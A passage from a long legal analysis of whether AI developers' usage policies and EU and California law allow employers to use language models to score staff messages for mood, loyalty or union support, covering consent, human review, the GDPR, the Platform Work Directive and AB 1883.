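OpenAI's clause on monitoring people takes their authorization into account, but its clause on evaluating and classifying them doesn't. An employee's agreement therefore can't make a forbidden classification acceptable, though OpenAI can grant an exception. Read literally, the classification clause would also ban much ordinary management. A manager who asks ChatGPT to help assess how well someone works in a team is evaluating that person's social behavior. OpenAI can't mean to forbid all such uses, because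 its policy elsewhere allows high-stakes employment decisions if a human reviews them. Davidson and colleagues complain that vague or contradictory terms leave researchers guessing what a company intended, and employers have the same problem.

Anthropic's tracking clause is more specific. Customers may not "target or track" a person without consent by monitoring things such as their online activities, communications or associations. The clause includes "analysis of previously collected data", so the same rule applies to running Claude over last year's emails and to scoring each message as it arrives. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article for product teams, lists HR software among the products affected. Anthropic also forbids building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance, which could apply to a vendor that has Claude write the code for a loyalty scorer.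 According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the latest changes clarify existing rules, so the company may already have considered stored messages covered.

Microsoft's 2026 changes to its product terms still refer to its April 2025 code of conduct as binding. The code's examples of sensitive attributes are gender, race, nationality, religion and specific age. They don't include union membership, although the list is open-ended.

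Salesforce has the clearest wording on unions. It forbids "explicitly predicting" protected characteristics, including trade union membership and "past, current, or future political opinions", and the ban is not limited to predictions from biometric data. The word "explicitly" leaves a gap, because a vendor could sell a score for "risk of workplace disruption" that is highest for union supporters.

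### Does a clause in an employment contract count as consent?

None of these policies defines consent. Suppose a dispatcher signed an employment contract that says "The company may monitor the use of its IT systems", and the employer now wants Claude to rate the dispatcher's loyalty.

Anthropic permits tracking "that individuals have agreed to", and its examples include fraud detection and anti-money laundering screening on a financial account. Bank customers normally agree to these checks by accepting the bank's terms, and they can't keep an account if they refuse. If that counts as agreement, the employer could plausibly argue that a clause in an employment contract does too, even if the dispatcher would have lost the job by refusing it.

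But a bank customer knows roughly what the bank is looking for. The dispatcher agreed to IT monitoring, which most people would take to mean checks for viruses or misuse, not a judgment of their loyalty. Anthropic's other example, a consumer app in which the user "has opted in", also suggests that the user made a specific choice. Few employers would want to write "We use AI to rate your loyalty from your emails" into a contract, but one that did would be in a much stronger position.

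Whether consent is "valid" under Microsoft's code probably depends on local law. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*, which the current code replaced, required customers to obtain valid consent "in accordance with all applicable laws" before identifying someone. EU data protection law makes it hard for employers to rely on consent, so the dispatcher's contract would probably not be enough there, though it might be in Texas. Microsoft requires "explicit" consent for inferring sensitive information, and a general sentence about IT systems doesn't provide that anywhere.

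Microsoft's privacy notice for workplace data lists emails, instant messages and inferences "to create a profile" of a person's characteristics, abilities and aptitudes. Reading such a notice makes employees aware of the profiling, but it doesn't mean they have consented to it.

Cornelißen advises that a feature analyzing identifiable employees' communications needs consent or another legal basis. Anthropic's tracking clause is stricter, since it mentions only consent. An employer that relied on a different legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in security, could follow Cornelißen's advice and still break Anthropic's policy.

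### Who can authorize access to a company mailbox?

Anthropic's computer security rules forbid tools that intercept communications or monitor devices "without authorization of the system owner". For a company mailbox, the system owner is normally the employer, which controls the mail server and can give a vendor the password. The employer's permission would therefore normally satisfy these rules.

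The tracking clause, however, requires the consent of the person being tracked. The employer's approval is therefore enough for Claude to connect to the dispatcher's mailbox, but not for it to use the contents to monitor the dispatcher.

OpenAI's monitoring clause also refers to authorization from the people whose information it is. The employer could reply that emails about deliveries are business records and not anyone's "private or sensitive information". That is plausible for deliveries, but much less so for a message to a spouse about money problems or a note about union dues, even if both are on the company's server. Software that scans the whole mailbox will process all of these messages, so the employer would need to filter out the private ones before profiling anyone, and the filter would have to scan them too.

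### What Anthropic's exclusion for aggregated analysis covers

Anthropic's exception for aggregated or anonymized analysis also applies to its clauses on tracking and scoring people, again on condition that nobody uses the analysis for a prohibited purpose. Cornelißen concludes that aggregated analysis with no link to individuals is unproblematic.

That is easier to accept for a report that 40% of Logistics messages concern scheduling than for a report that union support in one warehouse stands at 70 out of 100. The employer could argue that it isn't tracking anyone, since Anthropic's surveillance clauses mostly concern what customers do to particular people. By that argument, the exclusion would apply even if management planned to hire anti-union consultants for the warehouse.

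As with mood averages, the answer depends partly on how the software produced the 70. The exclusion fits much better if the software analyzed a pool of messages without names than if it guessed each worker's views and stored the guesses. Replacing names with employee numbers wouldn't be enough, because anyone with the staff list could match the numbers to names.

OpenAI's clauses on monitoring and classification refer to "individuals", which leads to a similar argument about how the employer obtained the total.

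### One suspected leak

Most of the policies give employers more room to use a language model to find the source of a specific leak, such as a confidential price list sent to a newspaper, than to score everyone's loyalty.

Microsoft restricts "ongoing surveillance" and "persistent tracking", terms that don't cover a single search. It also bans predicting crime from profiling alone, with the AI Act's exemption for assessments based on objective facts. Salesforce bans predicting someone's "likelihood to engage in criminal acts" but exempts tools designed specifically to identify security breaches.

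OpenAI forbids predicting crime based "solely" on personal traits or profiling. This wouldn't rule out a search for the price list, which relies on evidence. But the clause isn't limited to the police, so an ordinary employer could break it by using gloomy emails to predict who will steal trade secrets. The European Commission thinks the AI Act's similar ban rarely covers private companies.

Anthropic's policy is the most difficult for an investigator because its tracking clause has no exception for internal investigations, and asking a suspect for consent would warn them. Anthropic does exempt "authorized security research", but that more naturally means testing systems for weaknesses than reading a colleague's mail. The employer's safest course is to search for the document instead of watching a person, for example by asking Claude which outgoing messages contained the price list. Asking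 it to summarize everything a particular engineer has written since January would be tracking the engineer.

The general contract clause on monitoring IT systems is also more useful to the employer in a leak investigation than in loyalty scoring, because employees can reasonably expect their company to investigate a leak but have less reason to expect it to rate everyone when nothing has leaked. An investigation can also end once the employer knows who sent the file, whereas loyalty scoring can continue indefinitely, and no fact could clear an employee with a low score.

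### Human review and disclosure before discipline or dismissal

Developers impose further duties when AI output affects someone's job. Anthropic's latest policy replaced seven broad categories of high-risk use with 11 named areas, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The employment area covers hiring, promotion, shifts and pay, as well as evaluating a worker's "performance or behavior", including through discipline and dismissal.

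Suppose Claude gives the dispatcher a loyalty score of 31 out of 100 and recommends dismissal. Anthropic would require two things:

1. Before the employer acts, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it. Qualified means having the training or experience to evaluate the output. This person remains responsible for the decision.
2. The employer must clearly tell the dispatcher that AI produced the recommendation behind the decision. It doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic.

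An HR manager who sees only a score of 31 can't meaningfully review it. The manager would at least have to read the messages behind the score and consider other explanations, such as sarcasm or a bad week.

Anthropic exempts internal "summarization, or analysis" that isn't the ultimate recommendation, so the employer might say that the score is only background for HR's decision. A neutral summary of the dispatcher's complaints about overtime might qualify. A rating of the dispatcher is harder to fit into the exemption, because evaluating a worker's behavior is itself on the high-risk list.

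The employer also could not easily avoid review by automatically dismissing everyone who scores below 40. Anthropic exempts fixed rules only where the model exercises no judgment about the individual, and here the model used judgment to produce the score.

In August 2025, Anthropic said these duties applied only when outputs were "consumer-facing", so an employer could have argued that they didn't cover an internal HR report. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, and it expressly protects the person the decision is about.

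Other developers' requirements differ:

- OpenAI requires human review before customers automate high-stakes actions in employment. Its usage policies don't require the employer to tell the employee about the AI. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the latest changes to its high-stakes rules as a clarification.
- Microsoft requires appropriate human oversight where an application may have consequences for someone's employment opportunities. Customers must also disclose AI-generated decisions so that people don't mistake them for human ones.
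- Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights, and names employment as an example.
- Cohere bars automated determinations about individuals in employment, but exempts back-office uses such as summarizing documents.

Of the five developers that Davidson and colleagues compared in 2025, only DeepSeek had no specific requirements for high-stakes uses.

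Human review doesn't make a prohibited use acceptable. Anthropic's ban on tracking people without consent, for example, applies whether or not a manager checks the results.

### The loyalty score

In case 3, the employer's best argument under OpenAI's policy is that the classification clause only repeats the AI Act's ban on social scoring. The two are worded similarly, and the Act allows scores that don't lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Without some narrower reading of the clause, managers also couldn't use ChatGPT for performance reviews at all.

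But OpenAI left out the Act's conditions about how the employer treats people, and it added "profiling" as an example of what it forbids. The clause can cover loyalty scores without covering ordinary performance reviews, because a review assesses how someone does their job, while a loyalty score uses their complaints and jokes to predict what kind of employee they will be. OpenAI's policy therefore probably forbids case 3, even if the employees have agreed.

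The clause on trustworthiness scores in Anthropic's policy applies to scoring "without notification or their consent", so a secret loyalty score would break it. An employer that announces the scoring seems to satisfy the clause even if nobody consents, because in ordinary English the phrase means with neither, as in "without milk or sugar".

The tracking clause still requires consent, and scoring someone on a year of their emails involves monitoring their communications. The employer could object that this reading makes the word "notification" pointless, and that a specific rule about scores should override a general one about tracking. It could also cite Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a guide to AI agents (systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks). The guide forbids using agents to monitor people's online activities or behavior "without notification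 or consent", which suggests that notification is enough.

The word still has a purpose without that reading, because a company can rate people's trustworthiness without monitoring them, for instance from customer reviews. When Anthropic introduced the guide, it also said the examples were not meant to replace its usage policy. An employer that announces its loyalty scores but doesn't obtain consent is therefore probably still breaking the policy, though it could reasonably argue otherwise. Anthropic's policy seems to allow the scores if employees specifically agree to them, but it requires human review and disclosure if the employer uses the scores to make decisions about those employees.

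### The union guess

OpenAI's policy almost certainly forbids case 4. It prohibits "inferring sensitive attributes". Political opinions and union membership are both sensitive traits under EU law, and a score for union support is close to both. The employer therefore gains little by arguing that OpenAI doesn't define these attributes or mention unions, or that supporting a union differs from belonging to one. The clause also forbids profiling people by their personal traits in general. OpenAI separately forbids uses that interfere with people's "exercise of human rights", and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to form and join trade unions.

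Anthropic's wording gives the employer a stronger argument. Its policy names trade union membership, but only in a clause about categorizing people by their biometric data. The employer can argue that Anthropic considered the subject and chose not to cover categorization based on text.

That argument shows only that the biometric clause doesn't apply. The tracking clause covers monitoring a person's "communications, or associations" without consent, and an employer that searches staff emails for union supporters is monitoring their communications and arguably their associations too. The general contract clause about IT systems wouldn't count as consent, because nobody would understand it as permission to look for union sympathies. Anthropic's guide to agents is also broader than the biometric clause. It forbids using agents to analyze personal information from any source to create profiles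 based on people's "sensitive characteristics", and makes no exception for consent. An employer that tells Claude to go through the company's Slack workspace and list likely union supporters would be creating such profiles.

Workers often organize anonymously. Anthropic forbids identifying people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. An employer would break that rule if it had Claude compare writing styles to find out who runs an anonymous pro-union account, then moved that person to worse shifts.

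The other developers' clauses lead to different results for the two cases:

| Developer | Case 3: loyalty score | Case 4: union guess |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Forbidden if it would lead to unfair or detrimental treatment, or if it involves ongoing surveillance without valid consent | Probably forbidden without explicit consent |
| Salesforce | Forbidden if it explicitly predicts crime, unless the exception for security tools applies | Forbidden for membership; arguable for support |
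| Google | Forbidden if it monitors people without their consent | Forbidden if it monitors people without their consent |
| Cohere | Forbidden if the profiling, surveillance or scoring is illegal | Forbidden if the profiling or surveillance is illegal |

Microsoft's policy is less strict in practice for case 3 than its wording suggests. The company sells software that rates employees' insider risk, so it presumably doesn't regard all continuous monitoring of staff as forbidden surveillance. Cohere's policy forbids little in either case that isn't already illegal, so the employer has to look to the law for an answer.

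## Which other European laws apply to scoring employees' messages?

Even if the AI Act's emotion ban covers only biometric data, employers that score text must still comply with other European laws, most importantly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR applies to nearly all message scoring in the EU because a score linked to an identifiable employee is personal data. It has no specific rule on inferring emotions, but it forbids most guesses about union membership and requires employers to justify any other score. People who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo should also be protected by an explicit ban on emotion scoring, including scoring of text, but most member states missed the December 2026 deadline for adopting it.

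### The employer's justification under the GDPR

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent is one option, but employees must give it freely and be able to withdraw it at any time. The European Data Protection Board, whose members are the EU's data protection authorities, considers consent unsuitable for most processing at work, because people who depend on an employer may be afraid to refuse. It accepts consent where refusing has no consequences. In the Board's example, a film crew records in part of an office, and anyone who doesn't want to appear on camera can work at an equivalent desk elsewhere.

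Message scoring is harder to make optional because managers could see who had declined and might wonder why. The software would also have to remove those employees' messages, including quoted replies, from their colleagues' threads.

Employers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interests". The employer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that employees' interests don't outweigh its own. Preventing leaks and improving morale are both lawful interests. Necessity is harder to show for mood scores, because an employer can ask people how they feel in an anonymous survey. A survey won't reveal which employees are hiding their unhappiness, but few employers could show that they need to know.

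In 2022, Hungary's regulator issued an order against Budapest Bank's emotion analysis of voice data. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the regulator did not explicitly classify the data as specially protected biometric data. It treated the data as ordinary personal data, so an authority could apply the same reasoning to mood scores from text such as email.

Even with a legal basis, the employer must tell staff about the scoring. It will normally also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to employees and how to reduce them.

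### Guesses about union membership and politics

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal trade union membership, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or certain other sensitive traits, unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly (C-184/20). The case began when a director refused to file a declaration required by a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and the state ethics commission published declarations online. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name, so the Court held that publishing the name counted as processing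 sensitive data.

On that reasoning, Article 9 covers using a model to infer from jokes, complaints and meeting times that someone supports a union, even if the person never mentions one. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. This weakens any argument by the employer that a score of 70 out of 100 is only a guess. In 2024 the Court held that orders from an online pharmacy can be health data about the customer, even though the medicine may be for someone else.

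The exceptions in Article 9 don't help the employer much:

- Explicit consent has the same problem as ordinary consent, since employees can rarely refuse freely.
- The exception for obligations and rights under employment law can cover an employer that deducts union dues from wages. It doesn't cover guessing who might join.
- The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" might cover an organizer's posts on an open social media account. A message in a company Slack channel isn't public.

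Whether Article 9 covers mood is less clear, because its list includes health but not emotions. One month's score of −0.2 reveals little about an employee's health, but a label such as "probably depressed" reveals more, and a year of falling scores might too. Software that flags employees at risk of burnout therefore probably processes health data, even if its predictions are poor.

Article 9 may reach further. The Court said in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set. Taken literally, this would cover almost any company mailbox, since someone will have mentioned an illness or a union meeting. That would make it difficult to run an email server lawfully, so courts will presumably limit the rule. An employer that only stores such messages has a much better case than one that uses software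 to search them for signs of union support.

### Decisions based on a score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects, as dismissal does. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

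Having a manager sign the dismissal letter may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case, the credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An employee could argue the same about a loyalty score that managers almost always follow. The comparison is imperfect because the Court was worried about a gap in protection between two companies, and that gap is smaller when the same employer scores and dismisses people.

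Breaking these limits can lead to large fines. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

Employees can also ask for a copy of their scores. Where Article 22 applies, they have a right to a meaningful explanation of the logic involved. The Court decided in 2025 that handing over a complex formula is not enough. An employer that prompted a language model for a loyalty score may be able to offer only the prompt and the messages as an explanation.

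The right to request data may become weaker. The original text of the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would let companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That might include a request from an employee preparing an unfair dismissal claim. Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) reports the conclusion of a European Trade Union Institute study that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

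### Can an employer read staff messages at all?

The leading European judgment on monitoring employees' messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, from the European Court of Human Rights. That court isn't an EU court and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments bind states, so they affect private employers mainly through national courts.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company's rules banned private use of its computers. In July 2007, the company recorded his messages for about a week and then asked him about them. When he replied that he had used the account only for work, the company showed him a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some about his health and sex life. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

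In September 2017, the Court's Grand Chamber ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's right to respect for his private life and correspondence. He knew about the rule against private use, but didn't seem to have known in advance how far the monitoring would go or that the company might read what he wrote. The judges held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They awarded him €1,365 in costs and no compensation.

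The judgment sets out what national courts should consider in such cases:

1. Did the employer clearly tell staff in advance that it might monitor their messages, and how?
2. How far did the monitoring go? It matters whether the employer read the contents or only recorded who wrote to whom, how long it continued, and how many people saw the results.
3. Did the employer have legitimate reasons? Reading the contents requires stronger ones.
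4. Could it have used a less intrusive method?
5. What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results for the purpose it had stated?
6. Were there adequate safeguards, especially against reading messages without prior notice?

Scoring software analyzes the contents of everyone's messages, often for years and usually without any suspicion of the people who wrote them. An employer would argue that this is still less intrusive than a manager reading 45 pages. That is true for any single message, and fewer people may see the contents. The judgment doesn't deal with automated scoring, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the absence of a human reader. A notice to staff would help the employer, but it satisfies only one of the six points.

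The Court is more lenient when the employer has a specific suspicion. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it applied the same criteria to a supermarket that had secretly filmed its cashiers for ten days after large stock losses, and found no violation. The judgment would help an employer investigating a particular leak, but not one that rates all its employees' loyalty in case a leak occurs.

### What the AI Act will require from December 2027

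Under point 4 of Annex III to the AI Act, high-risk employment systems include those intended for deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behavior or traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers' "performance and behaviour". A loyalty score easily fits this description. A vendor would have difficulty arguing that mood is neither performance nor behavior if it promotes mood scores for performance reviews in its brochure.

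The AI Act exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare a file for a human to assess. Systems that profile people don't qualify, so a tool that scores individual employees isn't exempt.

The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A tool already on the market by then will generally stay exempt until someone significantly changes its design, which gives vendors a reason to launch early.

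From that date, the provider will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also:

- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts using the system at work;
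- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them;
- explain, on request, the role the system played in a decision that significantly affects someone.

An employer that builds a loyalty scorer on a general-purpose chatbot may have to meet the provider's duties too. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider.

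None of these duties gives workers a veto, and following them doesn't make message scoring lawful under the GDPR. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out another gap: the AI Act doesn't cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI, as a simple word list may. The GDPR still applies to such software.

### The Platform Work Directive

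The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, contains the clearest European ban on scoring messages for emotion or union support. It protects people who get paid work through a digital labor platform, such as food couriers, ride-hailing drivers, and cleaners or translators who find customers through an app. FRA's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency, gives the wording of Article 7. Five of its bans matter here:

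| Article 7(1) | What a platform may not do with automated systems | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of a worker | Scoring couriers' messages to the help desk for frustration |
| (b) | Process personal data relating to private conversations, including those with other platform workers and with representatives | Scanning a drivers' group chat |
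| (c) | Collect personal data while someone isn't working or offering to work | Logging what a driver posts on a day off |
| (d) | Process personal data to predict the exercise of fundamental rights, including freedom of association and collective action | Forecasting who will join a strike |
| (e) | Process personal data to infer union membership, political opinions, health, emotional state and other traits | Guessing from chats who belongs to a union |

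Point (a) refers to "any personal data", so the dispute over biometric data doesn't arise. Recital 42 describes data based on voice, keystrokes and facial expressions, so the legislators knew about limits to biometric data, but they didn't put one in point (a). They also left out the AI Act's exception for medical and safety reasons, so a platform couldn't defend a burnout detector by calling it medical.

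Points (d) and (e) together cover most ways of looking for union supporters. Point (e) covers inferring that someone is a union member, and point (d) covers predicting that workers will use their association rights. A platform that tries to find out who may join a union or strike therefore can't avoid the ban by saying it was looking for supporters rather than members. Point (d) also applies to predictions that name no one, so a platform that used its couriers' messages to forecast a strike in Milan would be processing personal data for a forbidden purpose.

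Loyalty isn't mentioned, so a loyalty score is the hardest case. A platform may not base the score on emotions or private conversations, or use it to predict a strike. Predicting that a courier will criticize the platform in public is arguably forbidden too, because freedom of expression is a fundamental right and the list in point (d) is open-ended. A score that uses only work messages to predict, for example, who will misuse customers' addresses may still be allowed.

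Consent doesn't lift these bans. According to Recital 39, platforms shouldn't rely on consent when processing workers' data, because workers often can't refuse without harming their position. The directive also requires a human to decide whether to suspend or terminate an account. Platforms must set up channels where workers can talk to each other privately, and must not monitor those conversations.

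The data rules protect self-employed people as well as employees, wherever the platform has its headquarters, but they cover only "platform work". The directive bars a ride-hailing company from scoring its drivers' messages for anger, but not those of the accountants in its head office. Ordinary employers, including a haulage firm that uses software to assign routes to its own drivers, are normally outside the directive because they don't organize work through a platform.

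A directive also needs national legislation to take full effect. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met it. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten states had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, and found that eight states, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft.

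If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, a courier there generally can't sue a private platform under Article 7 alone, because EU directives impose obligations on states rather than private companies. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the GDPR applies in the meantime. The Commission can also take late countries to the Court of Justice. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the Court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting its whistleblower rules too late.

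### National law and German works councils

Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers more strictly than the Act does. Article 88 of the GDPR similarly allows more specific national rules on employees' data.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court applies this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends to do with it. Software that scores named employees' messages almost certainly qualifies. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can ask a court to stop an employer that goes ahead without the council's agreement or the board's decision.

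This is much stronger than the AI Act's duty to inform workers. A council could insist that the software report only on large departments, delete individual scores at once and never search for union activity. It can also bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system.

The law limits what a works council can approve. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR's general requirements. In an earlier German case, a conciliation board had imposed a scheme to continuously record the individual work steps of an insurer's claims staff. The Federal Labor Court struck it down in 2017 because it intruded too far on their personality rights. Many German workplaces have no works council, so their employees depend on data protection law and individual claims.

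National courts can apply equality law as well. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalized riders who missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. The system reduced strikers' access to shifts without predicting who would strike.

### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing the Quality Jobs Act, which could extend some platform-work protections to ordinary workplaces. The Commission had not published the proposal as of 9 December 2026. According to CNews' *В Европе готовится закон о передаче работодателям данных о мозговой активности сотрудников* (2026), a Russian report based on the news service Rapporteur, publication is planned for 15 December and the text may still change.

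The leaked drafts have attracted attention mainly for their rules on brain data, such as readings from helmet sensors. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟拟立法限制AI读取员工脑数据* (2026), a Chinese report based on POLITICO, all three drafts that POLITICO saw would forbid employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their cognitive state. Two would allow monitoring of fatigue, attention and stress for physical safety. One would also require a human to make the final decision on dismissals and discipline.

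CNews describes the plan more as a permission, because national governments could let employers process such data where necessary for specific and justified purposes. Esther Lynch, who leads the European Trade Union Confederation, objects that "necessary" is broad enough to allow invasive surveillance.

Neither report mentions scoring messages. Labor law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to prohibit intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity in every sector. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy. Even if the Commission adopted all of this, employees might wait years for it. The deadline for national laws under the Platform Work Directive came five years after the Commission proposed the directive in December 2021.

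### Mood, loyalty and union scores under these laws

The table covers an employer that scores its whole workforce without a specific suspicion. The last column applies in countries that have put the directive into national law.

| Score from text | Ordinary employer in the EU | Digital labor platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Department's average mood | Possible with notice, a good reason and strong safeguards | Probably forbidden if the software scores individual workers' messages |
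| 2. Each person's mood | Hard to justify under the GDPR | Forbidden |
| 3. Each person's loyalty | Hard to justify; dismissing someone automatically because of the score is generally forbidden | Forbidden if it uses emotions or private conversations, or predicts the use of fundamental rights |
| 4. Each person's support for a union | Almost always forbidden | Forbidden |

The department average is the easiest score to defend. A large, truly anonymous average isn't personal data, but the employer still processes personal data when it uses employees' emails to calculate it. The employer's position would be strongest if it deleted the individual scores immediately, left out private messages and reported only on groups too large for anyone to guess a member's mood, though it would still have to explain why it didn't use a survey.

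Scoring each person's mood removes most of those safeguards and gives the employer little that it can legitimately use. Supporting unhappy employees is a decent purpose, but employees who want support can ask for it, and those who don't may have good reasons for not telling their employer how they feel.

An employer that holds valuable secrets has a stronger reason to score employees' loyalty. Even then, access logs and download limits protect files without judging the tone of people's emails. If the employer uses the score to decide whom to dismiss, it must also take account of Article 22 of the GDPR and, from December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties.

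The GDPR is clearer than the AI Act's ban on social scoring about whether an employer may use software to guess which employees support a union, particularly if the employer lists likely supporters but never acts on the list. The employer normally breaks Article 9 of the GDPR as soon as the software makes the guesses, even if nobody opens the list.

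## How do California and US labor law treat the same practice?

California's AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer their employees' emotions. The law isn't limited to biometric data, unlike the EU's ban as the Commission reads it. It doesn't cover guesses about union support, but the federal National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935 often does. Although the NLRA doesn't mention emotions or AI, it protects workers who organize, and employers can violate it by spying on them with any technology.

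### What AB 1883 forbids

GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which adds sections 1580 to 1583 to California's Labor Code. An employer may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". The law also bans using such tools to collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). The law sets no start date, so it takes effect on the state's default date of 1 January 2027.

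A "workplace surveillance tool" is any system, app or device that collects information about employees, or helps to do so, without a person watching them directly. This information can include their communications, their biometrics and how they behave. Because the definition lists communications and biometrics separately, "communications" must include something that isn't biometric, most obviously emails and chats.

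The bill's history supports this reading. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and analyses, shows that the bill originally defined emotion recognition technology as AI that analyzes a worker's "biometric data and physical state", such as facial expressions, vocal intonation and heart rate. In April 2026, the legislature amended the bill to delete that biometric definition and ban inferences about emotional states from any source. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) described the amendments as moving toward "largely technology neutral language".

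An employer could cite an analysis from August that still explained emotion recognition in terms of faces, heart rates and tone of voice. But California courts normally consult legislative history only when a statute's wording is ambiguous, and this wording is fairly clear.

A better argument for the employer is that its scoring software doesn't collect anything, because the mail server collects the messages without AI and the language model only analyzes them. A court would probably treat the two as one "system", especially if the scoring software copies messages out of Slack or Outlook. The argument is stronger when a manager pastes a single email into a chatbot.

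As in the EU, a simple word list may not count as AI, because California defines the term in a similar way.

Until a late change on 21 August, the bill banned AI surveillance tools "capable of" inferring emotions, which could have included almost any language model connected to staff messages. The enacted law bans using a tool "for" inferring emotions. An employer may therefore have Claude search its Slack workspace for a missing contract, even though Claude could also infer employees' moods from the messages.

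### Who is covered, and the exemptions

AB 1883 applies to private employers of any size and to public employers, including cities, school districts and the University of California. It protects employees, but the legislature removed independent contractors in August, and the definition of "employee" doesn't seem to include job applicants. The EU's ban protects both contractors and applicants. The EU also regulates vendors, while California's ban applies only to employers. AB 1883's ban applies even if employees consent.

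The law has an exemption for developing aircraft or national security, military, space or defense products. It applies only to operations covered by a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, and only if the tool is reasonably necessary to comply. A defense contractor couldn't use the exemption to measure morale in its accounts department.

The safety provision is badly drafted. It allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" the tool doesn't fit the description of the banned uses. This can mean two things:

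- Employers may infer emotions if they do so for safety.
- Employers may use surveillance tools for safety or any other purpose, as long as the tools don't infer emotions or collect neural data.

Under the second reading, the emotion ban has no safety exemption. The bill's history doesn't settle which reading is right. Before July, the bill expressly barred safety tools from using AI to infer emotions, and the legislature deleted that condition, which favors the first reading. The official summary of the July version also listed safety as an exemption, but the summary of the enacted law doesn't.

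If the first reading is right, an employer might be allowed to scan messages for signs that someone is about to become violent. A monthly mood score for every employee would be much harder to defend as a safety measure. There is no separate medical exemption, so a burnout program run by a company doctor would also have to qualify as a safety measure.

### Penalties and enforcers

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't explain how to count violations. If an employer scores 400 employees every month for a year, a court could count 4,800 violations, with penalties of up to $2.4 million, or treat the whole program as one violation, with a penalty of up to $500. An early version set the penalty "per employee for each violation", and an employer would cite the removal of those words to argue against counting each employee separately.

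The state's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can also sue, though the general law that lets them enforce the Labor Code is due to expire on 1 January 2029. Either can ask a court to stop the scoring and to award punitive damages and attorney's fees.

In August, the legislature removed a clause that would have let workers and their unions sue. The enacted text still says that "an employee" may recover a penalty, wording that seems to be left over from the earlier version. Employees may still be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them seek civil penalties under the Labor Code on the state's behalf, but a court would have to decide whether it applies here.

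### The union ban that California dropped

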